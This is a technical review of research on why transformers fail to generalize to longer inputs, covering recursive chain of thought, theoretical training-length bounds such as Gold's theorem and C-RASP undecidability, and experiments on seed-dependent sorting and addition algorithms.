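Yang and colleagues use description length to explain why a model's chain of thought can fail on longer problems. A model that writes out its steps usually puts them all in one growing sequence, which it can read in full at every step. When it computes add(square(double(2)), 1), the steps for double(2) are still in the sequence during the final addition. A *recursive model* starts a new sequence for every subproblem and passes back only the answer. When it does the squaring, its context contains the expression square(double(2)) and the returned value 4, but not the steps that produced the 4.

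The ordinary model could learn to ignore everything outside the current subproblem. Yang and colleagues prove that a transformer with a few extra layers, and a constant factor more weights, can simulate the recursive model exactly. The ordinary model's greater freedom also adds little to the number of examples needed on familiar kinds of problem. In the standard guarantee for a finite set of rules, making the set a million times larger adds only about 20 bits to the term that determines how many examples are enough.

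The freedom to read the full sequence matters more on unfamiliar problems, because it may allow a shortcut. Let f be a rule that reads the full sequence and fits the training data, and let g be the shortest rule that fits the data while reading only the current subproblem. The theorem is that if f is shorter than g, then f depends on irrelevant context. For at least one training subproblem, f gives the right answer in the original sequence but a different answer when the subproblem stands alone.

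Suppose f gave the same answers without the surrounding text. It would then fit the training data using only the subproblems, so it would be a rule of the same kind as g. But g is the shortest rule of that kind, so f can't be shorter.

A practical consequence of the theorem is that if the training set also contains every subproblem on its own, no consistent rule that uses the full sequence can be shorter than g. The theorem doesn't show that trained networks learn the shortest rule, or that a full-sequence rule shorter than g exists for a given task. Its converse is also false, because a learner can end up with a rule that depends on irrelevant context even when no shorter rule is available, for example when two rules are equally short.

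In the experiments, six-layer transformers evaluated expressions modulo 10. Some of the functions call themselves repeatedly, so a short expression can produce a long record of steps. The researchers trained both kinds of model on the same expressions, whose records had at most 595 tokens, and tested them on longer ones:

| Length of the record, relative to 595 tokens | Ordinary chain of thought | Recursive model |
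|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 | 79.0% | 99.3% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 | 24.5% | 99.3% |
| 1.5 to 2 | 14.2% | 99.6% |
| 3 to 5 | 10.1% | 92.4% |
| Over 5 | 9.7% | 76.4% |

The recursive model was still almost perfect where ordinary chain of thought had fallen to 24.5%. But this is weak evidence that description length was responsible, because both models used learned absolute position embeddings. Longer records probably took the ordinary model to positions whose embeddings had hardly been trained. The recursive model restarts its position count at one for each subproblem, so it mostly stayed within the positions covered in training. Undertrained embeddings could therefore explain much of the difference, whichever rule was shorter.

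The longest sequence the recursive model read for a single subproblem in training had 115 tokens, and some of the longest test problems exceeded that. Without those problems, its accuracy in the last row was 85.0%.

A further experiment gives more convincing evidence about the use of irrelevant context. The researchers included a cue in the full record that always matched the answer in training but not in the test set. In one version, the expression was add(square(square(Z)), Y), where Z was itself an expression with value z. In training, they chose Y so that the result always equalled z. For example, if z is 3, squaring it twice gives 81, which is 1 modulo 10, so Y is 2 and the answer is 3. The ordinary model could copy z from earlier in the record, but the recursive model had no access to it at the final step.

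The table gives the results after the researchers broke the link. All sums are modulo 10.

| Planted cue | Ordinary model: correct | Ordinary model: followed the cue | Recursive model: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The value z | 7.0% | 92.7% | 87.3% |
| A number in a hidden intermediate step | 0.3% | 99.3% | 86.0% |
| Sum of the first three values returned within Z | 10.3% | 88.0% | 95.7% |
| Sum of the last three values returned within Z | 1.0% | 79.7% | 99.7% |
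| Sum of the positions where Z's steps returned zero | 14.7% | 69.7% | 97.0% |
| Whether the answer stands at an even or odd position | 9.7% | 90.3% | 99.7% |

The last cue leads to a rule that depends only on position, and the ordinary model followed that rule in nine out of ten cases. This result identifies the rule the model learned, which the drop in accuracy on long records does not do.

It is less clear that the model learned these rules because they were shorter. Yang and colleagues did not measure the description length of the competing rules. In the position-sum version, the intended last step is to add two digits, and adding up the positions of all the zeros does not look simpler than that. Isolation also protects the recursive model only when it hides the cue. In versions that the researchers excluded from the main results, the value passed back to the final step revealed the cue,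 and the recursive model could learn the same shortcut.

### Why two states are not simple for a transformer

Recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time as an automaton does, tend to learn a parity rule that works at any length. Transformers don't process strings this way, and *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* cites several studies in which transformers could not fit even the training examples once the strings passed a certain length.

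*Can Transformers Really Do It All?* describes an explanation that Hahn and Rofin proposed in 2024. Parity is highly sensitive because changing any single bit changes the answer. Transformer weights that compute such functions are *sharp* solutions, meaning that small changes to the weights cause large errors, and these solutions are hard to find by training.

The way attention works makes this plausible. If attention averages over 100 bits, changing one of them from 0 to 1 moves the average by only 0.01, yet the network has to reverse its answer. With 1,000 bits, the change is 0.001. A rule that works at every length must therefore respond to ever smaller differences, while a length-related rule only has to respond to those that occur in training. The length-related rule is again the simpler one, in the sense that its weights don't have to be set as precisely.

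### A test of description length

If networks prefer rules with fewer stored constants, the preference should become stronger as a competing rule needs more of them. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this by training small transformers on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with the correct answer and once with a false one. The false answers came from a rule that replaced the product a × b with

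a × b + T[|a| mod K]

where T is a table of K fixed numbers. With K = 1, the rule always adds the same number. With K = 64, it has to store 64 entries, although the calculation is otherwise the same.

Krestnikov measured the share of probability that the network gave to the correct answer. A share of 50% means no preference, since correct and false answers were equally common. For networks with 86 million weights, the results were:

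| Correct answer compared with | K = 1 | K = 4 | K = 16 | K = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one false answer in the training data | 55.6% | 60.7% | 67.2% | 71.8% |
| All false answers the rule could have given | 55.6% | 51.9% | 52.6% | 51.3% |

The way probability is split among false answers can explain why the preference for the correct rule appears to grow in the first row. A network that hasn't memorized the table can't select the entry that applies, so it spreads the probability over as many as 18 false answers. Each one then looks unlikely next to the correct answer, even if together they are about as likely. The second row adds up the probabilities of the false answers, and the preference no longer grows with K. An earlier version of the paper reported a graded preference for rules with shorter descriptions, but Krestnikov withdrew that claim.

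The correct answer's share did depend on whether the network could predict the false answer. In models with 474 million weights, the share was 54.9% when the false answers were random and 43.4% when a single visible digit determined which false answer appeared. Even then, the correct answer remained more likely than the particular false answer that appeared in training. The lower share could reflect either a shift toward the false rule or less confidence in the correct one, and the saved results aren't enough to tell which.

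The test is limited as evidence about length because the models were small and the problems did not compare short inputs with long ones. The differences in description length were also small. A table of 64 entries with 18 possible values each takes about 270 bits, which may be too little to influence a network with 86 million weights.

The biggest difference from length generalization is that the training data contained both rules' answers to every problem. Neither rule fitted all the examples, so the networks had to divide probability between two contradictory answers. In length generalization, the competing rules agree on all the training data.

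## How long must the training inputs be?

Longer training inputs eliminate some of the rules that fit the short ones. The open questions are whether some length is always enough and whether anyone can work out that length in advance.

### Gold's theorem

E. Mark Gold's 1967 paper *Language Identification in the Limit* gave the first general answer, which Chen and colleagues restate for training lengths. A learner has a fixed list of candidate rules and receives the correct label for every string up to some length N. It returns the first rule in the list that fits all the labels. If the intended rule is in the list, the learner returns it for every N above some point.

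Suppose the task is parity and the list starts like this:

1. parity, but "no" for strings of more than 10 bits
2. parity, but "no" for strings of more than 20 bits
3. parity at every length
4. parity, but "no" for strings of more than 30 bits
5. parity, but "no" for strings of more than 40 bits, and so on

With strings of up to 10 bits, the learner returns the first rule. Some 11-bit strings contradict that rule, so the learner moves on to the second. At 21 bits it reaches full parity and stays there. The same happens with any list of rules. If the intended rule is the m-th, only m − 1 rules come before it, and each one that differs from it gives a wrong answer on some finite string, so a large enough maximum training length N rules them all out.

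When the training strings reach 21 bits, the rule that stops at 30 still fits all the data, as do infinitely many rules after it in the list. The learner chooses the right rule because of the order of its list, which is its inductive bias. If the list began with 999 capped rules, with limits of 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 9,990, the learner would need strings of 9,991 bits.

Gold's theorem requires only weak assumptions, so it covers finite automata, grammars and everything that transformers with finite precision can decide, with or without a chain of thought. *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that a class of rules is learnable in this sense if and only if its rules can be put in a list. The set of all possible ways to label every string can't be put in a list, so Gold's theorem doesn't contradict the no-free-lunch theorem.

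Real transformers fail on many of the tasks that the theorem covers. One reason is that gradient descent doesn't work through a list of rules. Even if it did, Chen and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't give a training length, and the length required may be impractically large. To calculate that length for a particular task, we would need to know the intended rule and its position in the list. No single length works for every rule in an infinite list. There are only finitely many ways to label the strings up to length N, so at least two of the rules must label all of them identically.

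Gold also considered a more cautious learner, which says "pass" until it is certain and then has to be right. This requirement is usually too strict. For example, if the intended rule could be any rule that accepts only finitely many strings, it might always accept a string longer than any the learner has seen, so the learner can never stop passing.

### Length complexity

Chen and colleagues get usable numbers by limiting how complex the intended rule can be. Choose a simplicity measure that allows only finitely many rules up to any given complexity, and let F_c be the set of rules with complexity c or less. The *length complexity* of this set is:

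N(F_c) = the smallest n such that any two different rules in F_c disagree on some string of at most n symbols

If the training strings are all shorter than N(F_c), two rules in F_c produce identical training data, so no learner can guarantee success for every rule in F_c. With all strings up to length N(F_c), a learner that returns the simplest consistent rule always succeeds. The rule it returns is no more complex than the intended one, so both are in F_c. They also agree on every string up to length N(F_c), so they are the same rule.

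This argument assumes that the learner sees the correct label of every string up to the given length and always finds the simplest rule that fits. Under these assumptions, Chen and colleagues obtain the following results:

| Class of rules | Complexity | Sufficient training length |
|---|---|---|
| Finite automata | number of states, c | 2c − 2 |
| Context-free grammars | length of the description, c | no computable bound |
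| One-layer C-RASP, restricted | largest whole number in the program, T | O(T²) |
| Two-layer C-RASP, restricted | T, and the number of first-layer heads, K | O(T^O(K)) |

The bound for automata follows from a standard method of comparing them. Together, the two automata have at most 2c states. Two states belong to the same group if they give the same answer for every continuation of up to k symbols. At k = 0 there are two groups, the "yes" states and the "no" states. Raising k by one either splits a group or leaves the groups unchanged for every larger k. Since 2c states can form at most 2c groups, there can be at most 2c − 2 further splits. Two automata that agree on every input of up to 2c − 2 symbols therefore agree on all inputs.

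For parity, c is 2, so strings of one and two bits are enough for a learner that returns the smallest consistent automaton. A developer who knew only that the intended rule had at most 21 states would need strings of up to 40 bits to be sure, and there are about 2.2 trillion of these. Finding the smallest automaton that fits a set of examples is also NP-hard, so this approach is impractical even in this simple case.

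The one-layer C-RASP programs have the form

accept if a × (number of ones) − b × (length) − d > 0

where a, b and d are whole numbers between −T and T, and a is positive. With a = 2, b = 1 and d = 0, the program accepts strings with more ones than zeros. The bound grows with the square of T, so doubling the largest number allowed in the program quadruples the length that the theorem asks for. In the two-layer version, each first-layer head checks at every position whether the share of ones so far is above some fraction, and the second layer weighs up how often each head found that it was. Chen and colleagues suspect that some of these programs really do need strings of about T^K symbols, but they have not proved it.

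### When nobody can calculate the length

A context-free grammar uses rewriting rules to describe strings. For example, a balanced string of brackets is either empty, a balanced string inside a pair of brackets, or two balanced strings in a row. There are only finitely many grammars of any given size c, so a sufficient training length exists for each c. But no single program can compute such a length for every c.

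Chen and colleagues prove that a computable bound on how long the training inputs must be exists exactly when an algorithm can decide whether any two descriptions define the same rule.

Suppose first that we have a computable bound. We can then compare two descriptions by calculating the sufficient length for the more complex one and running both on every string up to that length. If their outputs always match, they define the same rule.

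Suppose we have an algorithm that decides whether two descriptions define the same rule. To find a sufficient length for complexity c, we list all the descriptions up to c and use the algorithm to find the pairs that define different rules. For each such pair, we try longer and longer strings until the two descriptions disagree, which must happen eventually. The length of the longest string needed for any pair is sufficient for c.

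Mathematicians have long known that no algorithm can compare context-free grammars in this way, even grammars of a restricted kind called linear, so these grammars have no computable length bound. Yang and colleagues show that replacing short-to-long training with another computable order of examples doesn't help, because the obstacle is comparing the descriptions.

### Transformers

*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* proves that general C-RASP has the same problem once programs have two layers. The proof relies on the fact that no general method can decide whether a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers (Hilbert's tenth problem). It turns any such equation into a C-RASP program that accepts some string if the equation has a solution, and no string if it doesn't.

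The letters in a string stand for the variables, and the number of times each letter occurs gives its value. Addition is easy, since a program can check that the x's and y's together are as many as the z's. Multiplication needs a pattern. For 2 × 3 = 6 the string is:

xx zzyZZY zzyZZY zzyZZY

The string contains two x's, three y's and six z's, and the capital letters are extra symbols used for checking. At every y, the program checks that the z's so far outnumber the Z's by exactly the number of x's. At every Y, it checks that there have been equally many z's and Z's. These checks force all the blocks of z's and Z's to have the same length, so the number of z's must be the number of x's times the number of y's.

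If there were a computable length bound, anyone could solve Hilbert's problem by checking whether this program and one that rejects everything agree on every string up to the bound. So no computable bound exists for C-RASP, or for transformers that round their numbers everywhere except inside attention, which can compute exactly the same rules as C-RASP. Even a perfect learner that is given every string up to a length of its choice, and a limit on the size of the intended program, has no general method for determining when that length is enough.

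This result doesn't apply to the restricted two-layer programs that Chen and colleagues studied, because those programs can't use constants such as the 4 in "at most 4 more a's than b's". For example, they can't recognize brackets nested up to a fixed depth, which general two-layer C-RASP programs can.

If a transformer also rounds its numbers inside attention, it can count only up to a fixed limit, and a computable bound exists again. The bound is exponential in the transformer's size, and the paper proves that the worst case requires an exponential bound. A one-layer transformer with p bits of precision can accept exactly the strings that contain at least 2^p a's. Strings with fewer than 2^p symbols cannot distinguish this rule from one that rejects everything, so with 16 bits the training data must include a string of at least 65,536 symbols.

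The example also shows why automata need much shorter training inputs than programs do. As with capped parity, doubling a cutoff roughly doubles the size of the automaton but adds only one bit to a program that stores the cutoff as a number. A learner that prefers short programs may therefore have to see very long strings before a cutoff beyond their length makes a program too long to be preferred.

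*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* argues that learning must be even harder in ordinary training, which uses only some of the strings and searches imperfectly. This holds for guarantees that cover every rule of a given size, but a particular task may not need long strings, because a learner that happens to favor the right rule can find it early. For example, a learner with full parity at the top of its list can find that rule early. The result is also only one possible explanation for the failures seen in experiments. Transformers with enough capacity for the right rule have generalized from length 50 to 150, or from 40 to 500, and then got worse.

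### How many strings, and which ones

*Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* shows that a learner can skip most of the strings within an exponential length bound, even though there are 2^n binary strings of length n. Some strings become short when repeated blocks are written with a count, so that a thousand a's in a row become "a, 1000 times". If two programs compute different functions, and both either have one layer or count only up to fixed limits, they give different outputs on some string whose compressed form is at most polynomially long in the size of the programs. The learner therefore needs only the strings that compress this well. Their number is exponential in program size, whereas the previous bound was doubly exponential. Before compression, these strings can still be extremely long.

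The researchers use this result to explain a puzzle about parity. Full parity has no C-RASP program, but a version that accepts only strings with an even number of a's, up to a maximum of 2k, does have one. Transformers should therefore be able to learn this version at all lengths, yet experiments show them failing even for moderate k. The program has to list every permitted count:

number of a's = 0, or 2, or 4, … or 2k

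Its size grows in proportion to k, so the bound on the number of examples is exponential in k. A program that checks for more than k a's only has to store the number k, which takes about log₂ k bits, so its bound is polynomial in k. In the paper's experiments, transformers generalized almost perfectly on the second task and failed on the first.

This fits the theory, but the exponential figure is only an upper bound. That many examples would be enough for a perfect learner, but the real requirement could be lower. The failure could also have occurred because transformers are hard to train on functions as sensitive as parity.

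### Bounds for approximate answers

All the results so far require the learned rule to be exactly right on every string. Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, require only approximate agreement. They consider two limit transformers, Huang and colleagues' idealized models with unlimited context, whose outputs differ by at most ε on every input up to length N. They ask how large N must be for the outputs to stay close on inputs of any length.

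The proof replaces each long input x with a short one, z, that has nearly the same effect on both models. A one-layer model roughly averages over the tokens it attends to, so its output depends on the proportions of different tokens, and a short string can have nearly the same proportions as a long one. So if the two models agree closely on z, they must also agree closely on x.

For one layer, the sufficient length is of the order of the larger of these two numbers:

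2^(p/γ)

L² Δ⁷ S⁶ τ² / ε²

In the second number, L measures the size of the weights, Δ is the period of the positional encoding, S is the number of different tokens, and τ is how far back the model can look for a token at a particular distance. Halving the permitted error multiplies this number by 4, and doubling the period multiplies it by 128.

The first number comes from rounding. Let γ be the smallest gap between the highest attention score and any lower one. In a limit transformer, on an input of N tokens, a token whose score is γ below the highest gets a weight of N^(−γ) relative to the top-scoring tokens. With p bits of precision, this weight rounds to zero once N reaches 2^(p/γ), and at longer lengths the model averages only over the top-scoring tokens. With 16 bits and a gap of 1, this happens by 65,536 tokens. With a gap of ½, the formula gives 4.3 billion, although Izzo and colleagues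 note that attention can become this selective at much shorter lengths.

They also have a bound for two layers. This doesn't contradict the proof that no such bound is computable, because their models have to respond smoothly, while C-RASP programs depend on abrupt comparisons. For example, when a string of 1,001 a's and b's changes from 501 a's to 500, the proportion of a's barely moves, but the answer to "are there more a's than b's?" switches from yes to no.

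Izzo and colleagues also trained ordinary small transformers on tasks with smooth answers, such as averaging the bits at every p-th position. The error levelled off as the test strings got longer, at a lower level after training on longer strings and at a higher level when p was larger. These results agree with the theory about which tasks need longer training strings, but they are weak evidence about tasks such as copying, where a nearly correct rule eventually produces a wrong symbol.

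A further theorem covers average error, under the condition that short and long strings mix their tokens in a similar way. No bound is possible without some condition like this, because if certain tokens occurred only in strings of more than a million symbols, shorter strings would give no information about how to handle them.

### A few long strings or many short ones

In practice, developers have only a sample of strings and must divide a limited budget between how many to use and how long they are. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, work out how the two trade off for transformers with fixed precision and no positional encoding.

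One of their tasks is to decide whether a string contains all 15 letters of an alphabet. The answer is "no" for every string shorter than 15 letters, so training strings that short also fit the rule of always answering "no". At length 15, only about three random strings in a million contain every letter. At length 50, about 60% do.

The general theorem extends this idea. Once a fixed-precision transformer of this type has registered that something occurred, it can't go back to its earlier state, so it moves through a limited number of stages. The same is true of an automaton that tracks whether the learned and intended rules have disagreed yet. If C is an upper limit on its number of steps, two transformers that agree on every string up to length C agree on all strings. For random strings from an alphabet of s symbols, each new symbol has a chance of at least 1/s of moving the automaton forward,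 as long as it has somewhere to go. Let a(K) be the probability of at least C successes in K attempts, each with a chance of 1/s. After training on N random strings of up to K symbols, the error rate on longer strings is, with high probability, at most:

(s/(s − 1)) × B / (N × a(K))

B depends mainly on the sizes of the learned and intended transformers. The next table applies the formula to an alphabet of two symbols with C = 10. The last two columns are relative to the number of strings needed when they are very long.

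| Training length K | a(K) | Strings needed | Total symbols needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | no guarantee | no guarantee |
| 10 | 0.001 | 1,024 | 10,240 |
| 12 | 0.019 | 52 | 622 |
| 15 | 0.151 | 6.6 | 99 |
| 20 | 0.588 | 1.7 | 34 |
| 25 | 0.885 | 1.1 | 28 |
| 40 | 0.9997 | 1.0 | 40 |

Just above the threshold, making the inputs slightly longer greatly reduces the number of examples needed. Beyond about s × C symbols, which is 20 here, extra length reduces it very little, and the budget is better used for more strings.

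The theorem assumes a learner that fits every training string. In the main version, this learner draws random weights until a set fits, which favours rules that many settings of the weights produce. Henry and colleagues tested the predictions with ordinary gradient-based training, keeping only the runs that reached perfect training accuracy. As predicted, longer training strings greatly reduced the number of examples needed to succeed on strings five times as long as those in training. More complex tasks needed longer strings and more of them. The size of the trained network mattered less than the theory suggests.

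This is the most practical of the results, and it is consistent with the success of priming with a few long multiplications. But a developer can't use it to choose a training length. One of the two formulas for C includes the number of values that the number format can represent, raised to the power of one plus the width of an attention head. For a 16-bit format and a width of 64, that is up to 2^1040. The other formula doesn't include this power but grows quickly with the size of the alphabet. The theorem also doesn't cover absolute positional encodings, which are the source of truncated addition.

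### Other ways for problems to grow

A bound on length holds only when a model is trained on all strings up to one length and tested on longer ones. Problems can also get harder in other ways, such as needing more carries, more steps or deeper recursion, and Yang and colleagues prove that a length bound gives no guarantee in these cases.

Given any three different yes-or-no rules on an infinite set of inputs, at least two must agree on each input, because there are only two possible answers. Since there are only three pairs of rules, some pair agrees on infinitely many inputs. If the training examples come from those inputs first, a learner with only these three rules to choose from can see any number of examples and still be unable to tell that pair apart.

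The order of the inputs can also be very favourable. Yang and colleagues show that, for any list of rules, the inputs can be arranged in stages so that the first m rules are all distinguishable after m stages. Each stage adds inputs on which the next rule differs from the earlier ones. Constructing such an order requires knowing which wrong rules are candidates and on which inputs they fail.

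## Which rule did training settle on, and how can one tell?

Most of the theorems on training length describe a learner that always picks the same rule from the same examples. Ordinary training starts from random weights and usually goes through the examples in a random order. A number called the *seed* fixes these random choices. Two runs that differ only in their seed can fit the same examples but learn different rules, so the data and the architecture don't always determine which rule a network learns.

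### Two ways to sort sixteen numbers

Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, trained small transformers to sort lists of 16 different whole numbers, in most cases between 1 and 256. The networks had two layers, one more than sorting requires. Each layer had one attention head, and there was no positional encoding. The runs differed only in their starting weights, and the examples came in the same order each time. The trained networks sorted random lists of 16 numbers perfectly.

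The researchers then switched off the second attention layer in each trained network. Some networks still sorted every list, others got almost none right, and few fell in between. Switching off the first attention layer made all of them fail. Gatmiry and colleagues call a network *single-stage* if it doesn't need the second attention layer and *two-stage* if it does. Only the two-stage networks sorted longer lists, of up to 256 numbers, almost perfectly.

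To write the next number, a network has to find the smallest number in the list that is larger than the one it has just written. In a single-stage network, attention picks out a few candidates slightly larger than the current number (about 3.6 of them on average for lists of 16). The parts of the network that process each position separately then seem to choose among them.

In a two-stage network, the first attention layer mostly handles cases where the next number is very close, and the second takes over as the distance grows. The first layer also appears to pass on a rough upper limit for the next number, so that the second layer has less to search through. Forcing the first layer to attend to a different number usually moved the second layer's focus too, and that focus rarely went past the number chosen for the first layer. At average distances, the second layer attended most strongly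 to the correct number about 99.5% of the time, compared with 86% for the first.

### Long lists are crowded lists

The two solutions come apart on long lists because the numbers there are closer together. If a list contains K different numbers between 1 and N, the mean gap between neighbours in the sorted list is (N + 1)/(K + 1). The share of gaps that are exactly 1 is K/N. For N = 256:

| Numbers in the list | Mean gap | Share of gaps equal to 1 |
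|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15.1 | 6% |
| 32 | 7.8 | 12.5% |
| 64 | 4.0 | 25% |
| 128 | 2.0 | 50% |
| 256 | 1.0 | 100% |

The single-stage networks' weakness is more likely to be crowding, where several numbers in a row are close together and all attract attention, than isolated gaps of 1. At eight times the training length, these networks spread attention over 8.7 candidates on average, compared with 3.1 in the first layer of two-stage networks. Isolated gaps can't be the whole problem, because about 63% of random 16-number lists contain at least one and the single-stage networks sorted such lists without trouble.

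So a network can fail on long inputs without having learned anything like a maximum length. As far as these experiments show, the single-stage networks are sensitive to crowding, and crowding increases with length when the range of numbers stays the same.

This also means a short list can expose the weaker solution. One example is a shuffled list of 16 consecutive integers, such as 40 to 55. Only 241 of the about 10²⁵ possible sets of 16 numbers are consecutive, and training used roughly 250 million lists, so the networks almost certainly never saw one. Single-stage networks failed to sort these lists, while two-stage networks succeeded.

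Longer training lists reduced this weakness. Single-stage networks trained on lists of 32 numbers placed 89% of the numbers correctly in a fully consecutive list, and those trained on lists of 64 placed all of them correctly. But longer training lists also made large gaps rarer, and the networks got worse at handling them. Each network could handle gaps up to a certain size and failed abruptly beyond it, and that limit shrank as the training lists got longer.

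### Steering the outcome

In a version with numbers up to 128, the researchers set the typical size of the starting weights to 0.01 in both layers and trained 100 networks, 26% of which became two-stage. When they raised the second layer's value to 0.013, all of the networks became two-stage, and when they instead raised the first layer's to 0.012, none did.

Gatmiry and colleagues suggest that a layer with larger starting weights also receives larger updates at first, so it develops sooner. If the first layer can solve the task before the second becomes useful, there is no training pressure for the second to contribute. Task difficulty also mattered, as nearly all networks were single-stage with numbers up to 64, and most were two-stage with numbers up to 512. Making the networks wider made single-stage solutions more common.

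The pattern reversed when the task was to find the smallest number in a list. These lists had 16 numbers between 1 and 4,096 and could contain repeats. Here the single-stage networks did better on longer lists than the networks that used both layers, so neither the simpler nor the more complex solution is better in general.

The two-stage networks had trouble when many numbers were close to the minimum, which happens more often in longer lists. The single-stage networks coped better with that but worse with duplicates. A possible reason is that duplicates add up in attention. If the minimum has attention score a₁ and each of n copies of the next number has score a₂, the minimum gets more weight than all the copies together only if:

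e^a₁ > n × e^a₂, or equivalently a₁ − a₂ > log n

With 10 copies the scores have to differ by more than 2.3, and with 100 copies by more than 4.6.

The sorting result also depends on having one attention head per layer. With two heads, the single-stage networks also sorted longer lists. Among four-layer networks with one head per layer, those that needed only the first attention layer still failed on longer lists, and those that used more layers still succeeded.

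### Earlier evidence from addition

Price, Zaremba and Sutskever had noticed the effect of the seed long before, in *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU* (2016). They studied a network that applies the same small set of operations repeatedly, with more repetitions for longer inputs, and trained about 15 copies with different seeds on each of 13 tasks. For one of the larger versions of the network, every run had a training error below 1%, but only 53% of runs stayed below 1% on much longer inputs.

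In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (Zhou, Alon and colleagues, 2024), transformers learned to add numbers of up to 40 digits, with column labels and the answer written from the units upwards. Ten runs saw the same examples in the same order but had different starting weights. All ten were perfect at the training lengths, with training losses close to zero. On 100-digit sums, the best run was over 98% accurate, while others did far worse, some scoring near zero. Changing the order of the examples also made a large difference, although some starting weights gave good results with almost any order. Larger models and stronger weight decay did not remove the variation.

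A wide spread in scores doesn't prove that the runs learned different rules. Zhou and colleagues examined wrong answers to 100-digit sums, leaving out two runs with almost no correct answers. In the remaining runs, more than 90% of the wrong answers had a single incorrect digit, with no systematic pattern. These networks may have followed column addition with occasional slips. With other positional encodings, the networks often misidentified where the sum started or ended and stopped too early, which looks more like a wrong rule.

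In a later study, *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained transformers from hundreds of seeds, enough to show how the results were distributed. They trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested on 40. At many model sizes, the runs formed two groups, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed. Both groups were still visible under a continuous measure of error, so the split was not just a result of all-or-nothing scoring, which marks an answer wrong for one bad digit. As the models got larger, the share of successful runs rose gradually. A developer who trains one model of each size could still see a sudden jump in ability, because one run fell in the failing group and the next in the successful one.

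Results for recurrent networks also vary between seeds. In *Attending to Memory Writes Reduces Seed Variability in Recurrent Length Generalization*, Goo, Yun and Jung (2026) trained a recurrent network with short-range attention to keep a running sum modulo 5 over up to 40 numbers. At 80 numbers, its accuracy averaged 69% over seven seeds, with a standard deviation of 22 percentage points.

### When short inputs are enough

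Whether a short test can distinguish two rules depends on where they differ. Ordinary and truncated addition give the same answers for all numbers below 1000, so telling them apart requires trying longer numbers or looking inside the network. The two sorting solutions agree on *likely* short lists but differ on some unlikely ones, so a well-chosen short list is enough.

Unusual inputs matter in long tests too. The networks that Price and colleagues trained on addition got more than 99% of random long sums right, including sums of 100-digit numbers, but they often failed when a carry had to travel a long way. In random binary numbers, the chance that a carry travels k places is 2⁻ᵏ, which for 20 places is about one in a million. Random test sets and random training data will therefore rarely contain such a sum. A network that was nearly perfect on random multiplications of up to 100 digits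 could get 2 × 2 right but fail when each 2 had a long row of zeros in front of it.

A high score on long random inputs is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Targeted tests are better, but they require some idea of how the rule might fail. Gatmiry and colleagues had such an idea for sorting because they had already studied the role of gaps.

### Removing a part of the network

Switching off a layer is a quick way to test whether the trained network depends on that layer for the inputs tested, and it needs no long inputs. In the main sorting experiment, the result also predicted which networks would handle long lists, but only because the researchers had already compared the two groups on long lists. The same test would be misleading for finding the minimum, where the prediction is reversed, or for sorting with two heads per layer, where single-stage networks do well.

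The result can also depend on the inputs. Without their second attention layer, most two-stage networks failed on almost every random list but still worked when the next number was exactly 1 higher. Testing only consecutive integers would have misclassified many of them.

A part that a trained network doesn't need may still have influenced what it learned. Goo and colleagues gave their recurrent network an extra attention module that could make small corrections to its memory updates. With the module in the top layer, average accuracy at length 80 was 70.8%, and the standard deviation fell from 22 points to 8. Switching the module off after training lowered the average only to 70.6%, so examining just the finished network could miss the module's effect on training. In the bottom layer, tested with only three seeds, switching it off lowered accuracy from 62.6% to 22.6%, close to the 20% expected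 from guessing.

### Prompts that break the usual pattern

The counting task in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* shows how to test separate steps of a rule. The prompt gives a first and a last number, and the network writes all the numbers from one to the other. On a correct count, several rules give the same answers. To find the next number, the network could add one to the last number it wrote, or add the number of tokens written so far to the first number in the prompt.

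The random sequences that the researchers fed to the counting networks distinguish between such rules. Suppose the prompt asks for a count from 2 to 5, and the output so far is 2, 90, 17. A network that adds one to the latest number continues with 18, while a network that works from position continues with 2 + 3 = 5, because the output already has three numbers.

They checked four things:

- Does the network begin with the first number in the prompt?
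- Does it stop after the last number in the prompt?
- Does it otherwise add one to the latest number?
- Does it avoid stopping before it reaches the last number?

The networks' near-perfect results on starting and adding one are good evidence against the position rule. However, networks trained on short counts often failed to stop at the right number in long random sequences. Networks that generalized poorly also stopped too early, even at lengths they had trained on. The random sequences revealed a fault in how the networks decided when to stop, which ordinary counts of the same length had not shown.

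These tests cover only the behaviour that someone thought to test. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* acknowledges that there is no easy way to check formally whether a transformer follows the intended algorithm internally. The researchers also tested one network for each maximum training length, chosen because it generalized well, so networks trained from other seeds may behave differently.

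Failing such a test doesn't always mean that a rule is length-related, either. A network could calculate from the prompt that a count from 2 to 5 has four numbers, and stop after writing four. It would fail the stopping test on random sequences, but if it could calculate and count exactly, it would stop correctly on genuine counts of any length.

### Looking for a known algorithm

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) looked inside the networks instead. The networks had to follow three or five objects through a series of rearrangements and give their order after each one. In most experiments, they started from Pythia-160M, a small language model pretrained on general text, and trained it further on sequences of 100 rearrangements.

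They began with four algorithms that a transformer might use and worked out what each should look like from the inside. The models showed signs of two of them:

- **Associative:** The network combines neighbouring rearrangements. After one layer a position holds the combined effect of two, after two layers of four, and after seven layers of up to 128, which is enough for the whole sequence.
- **Parity-associative:** Any rearrangement is a series of swaps between two objects. The network first works out whether the total number of swaps is odd or even, which rules out half of the possible orders. It then finds the right one among the rest by combining rearrangements.

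The researchers' main test was *activation patching*. They changed the first rearrangement in a sequence, which changed the right answer. While the network processed the altered sequence, they replaced some of its internal values with the values it had computed for the original. If the network then gave the original answer, those values carried the relevant information. In an associative network, the stretch of the sequence they had to restore grew exponentially from layer to layer, as expected.

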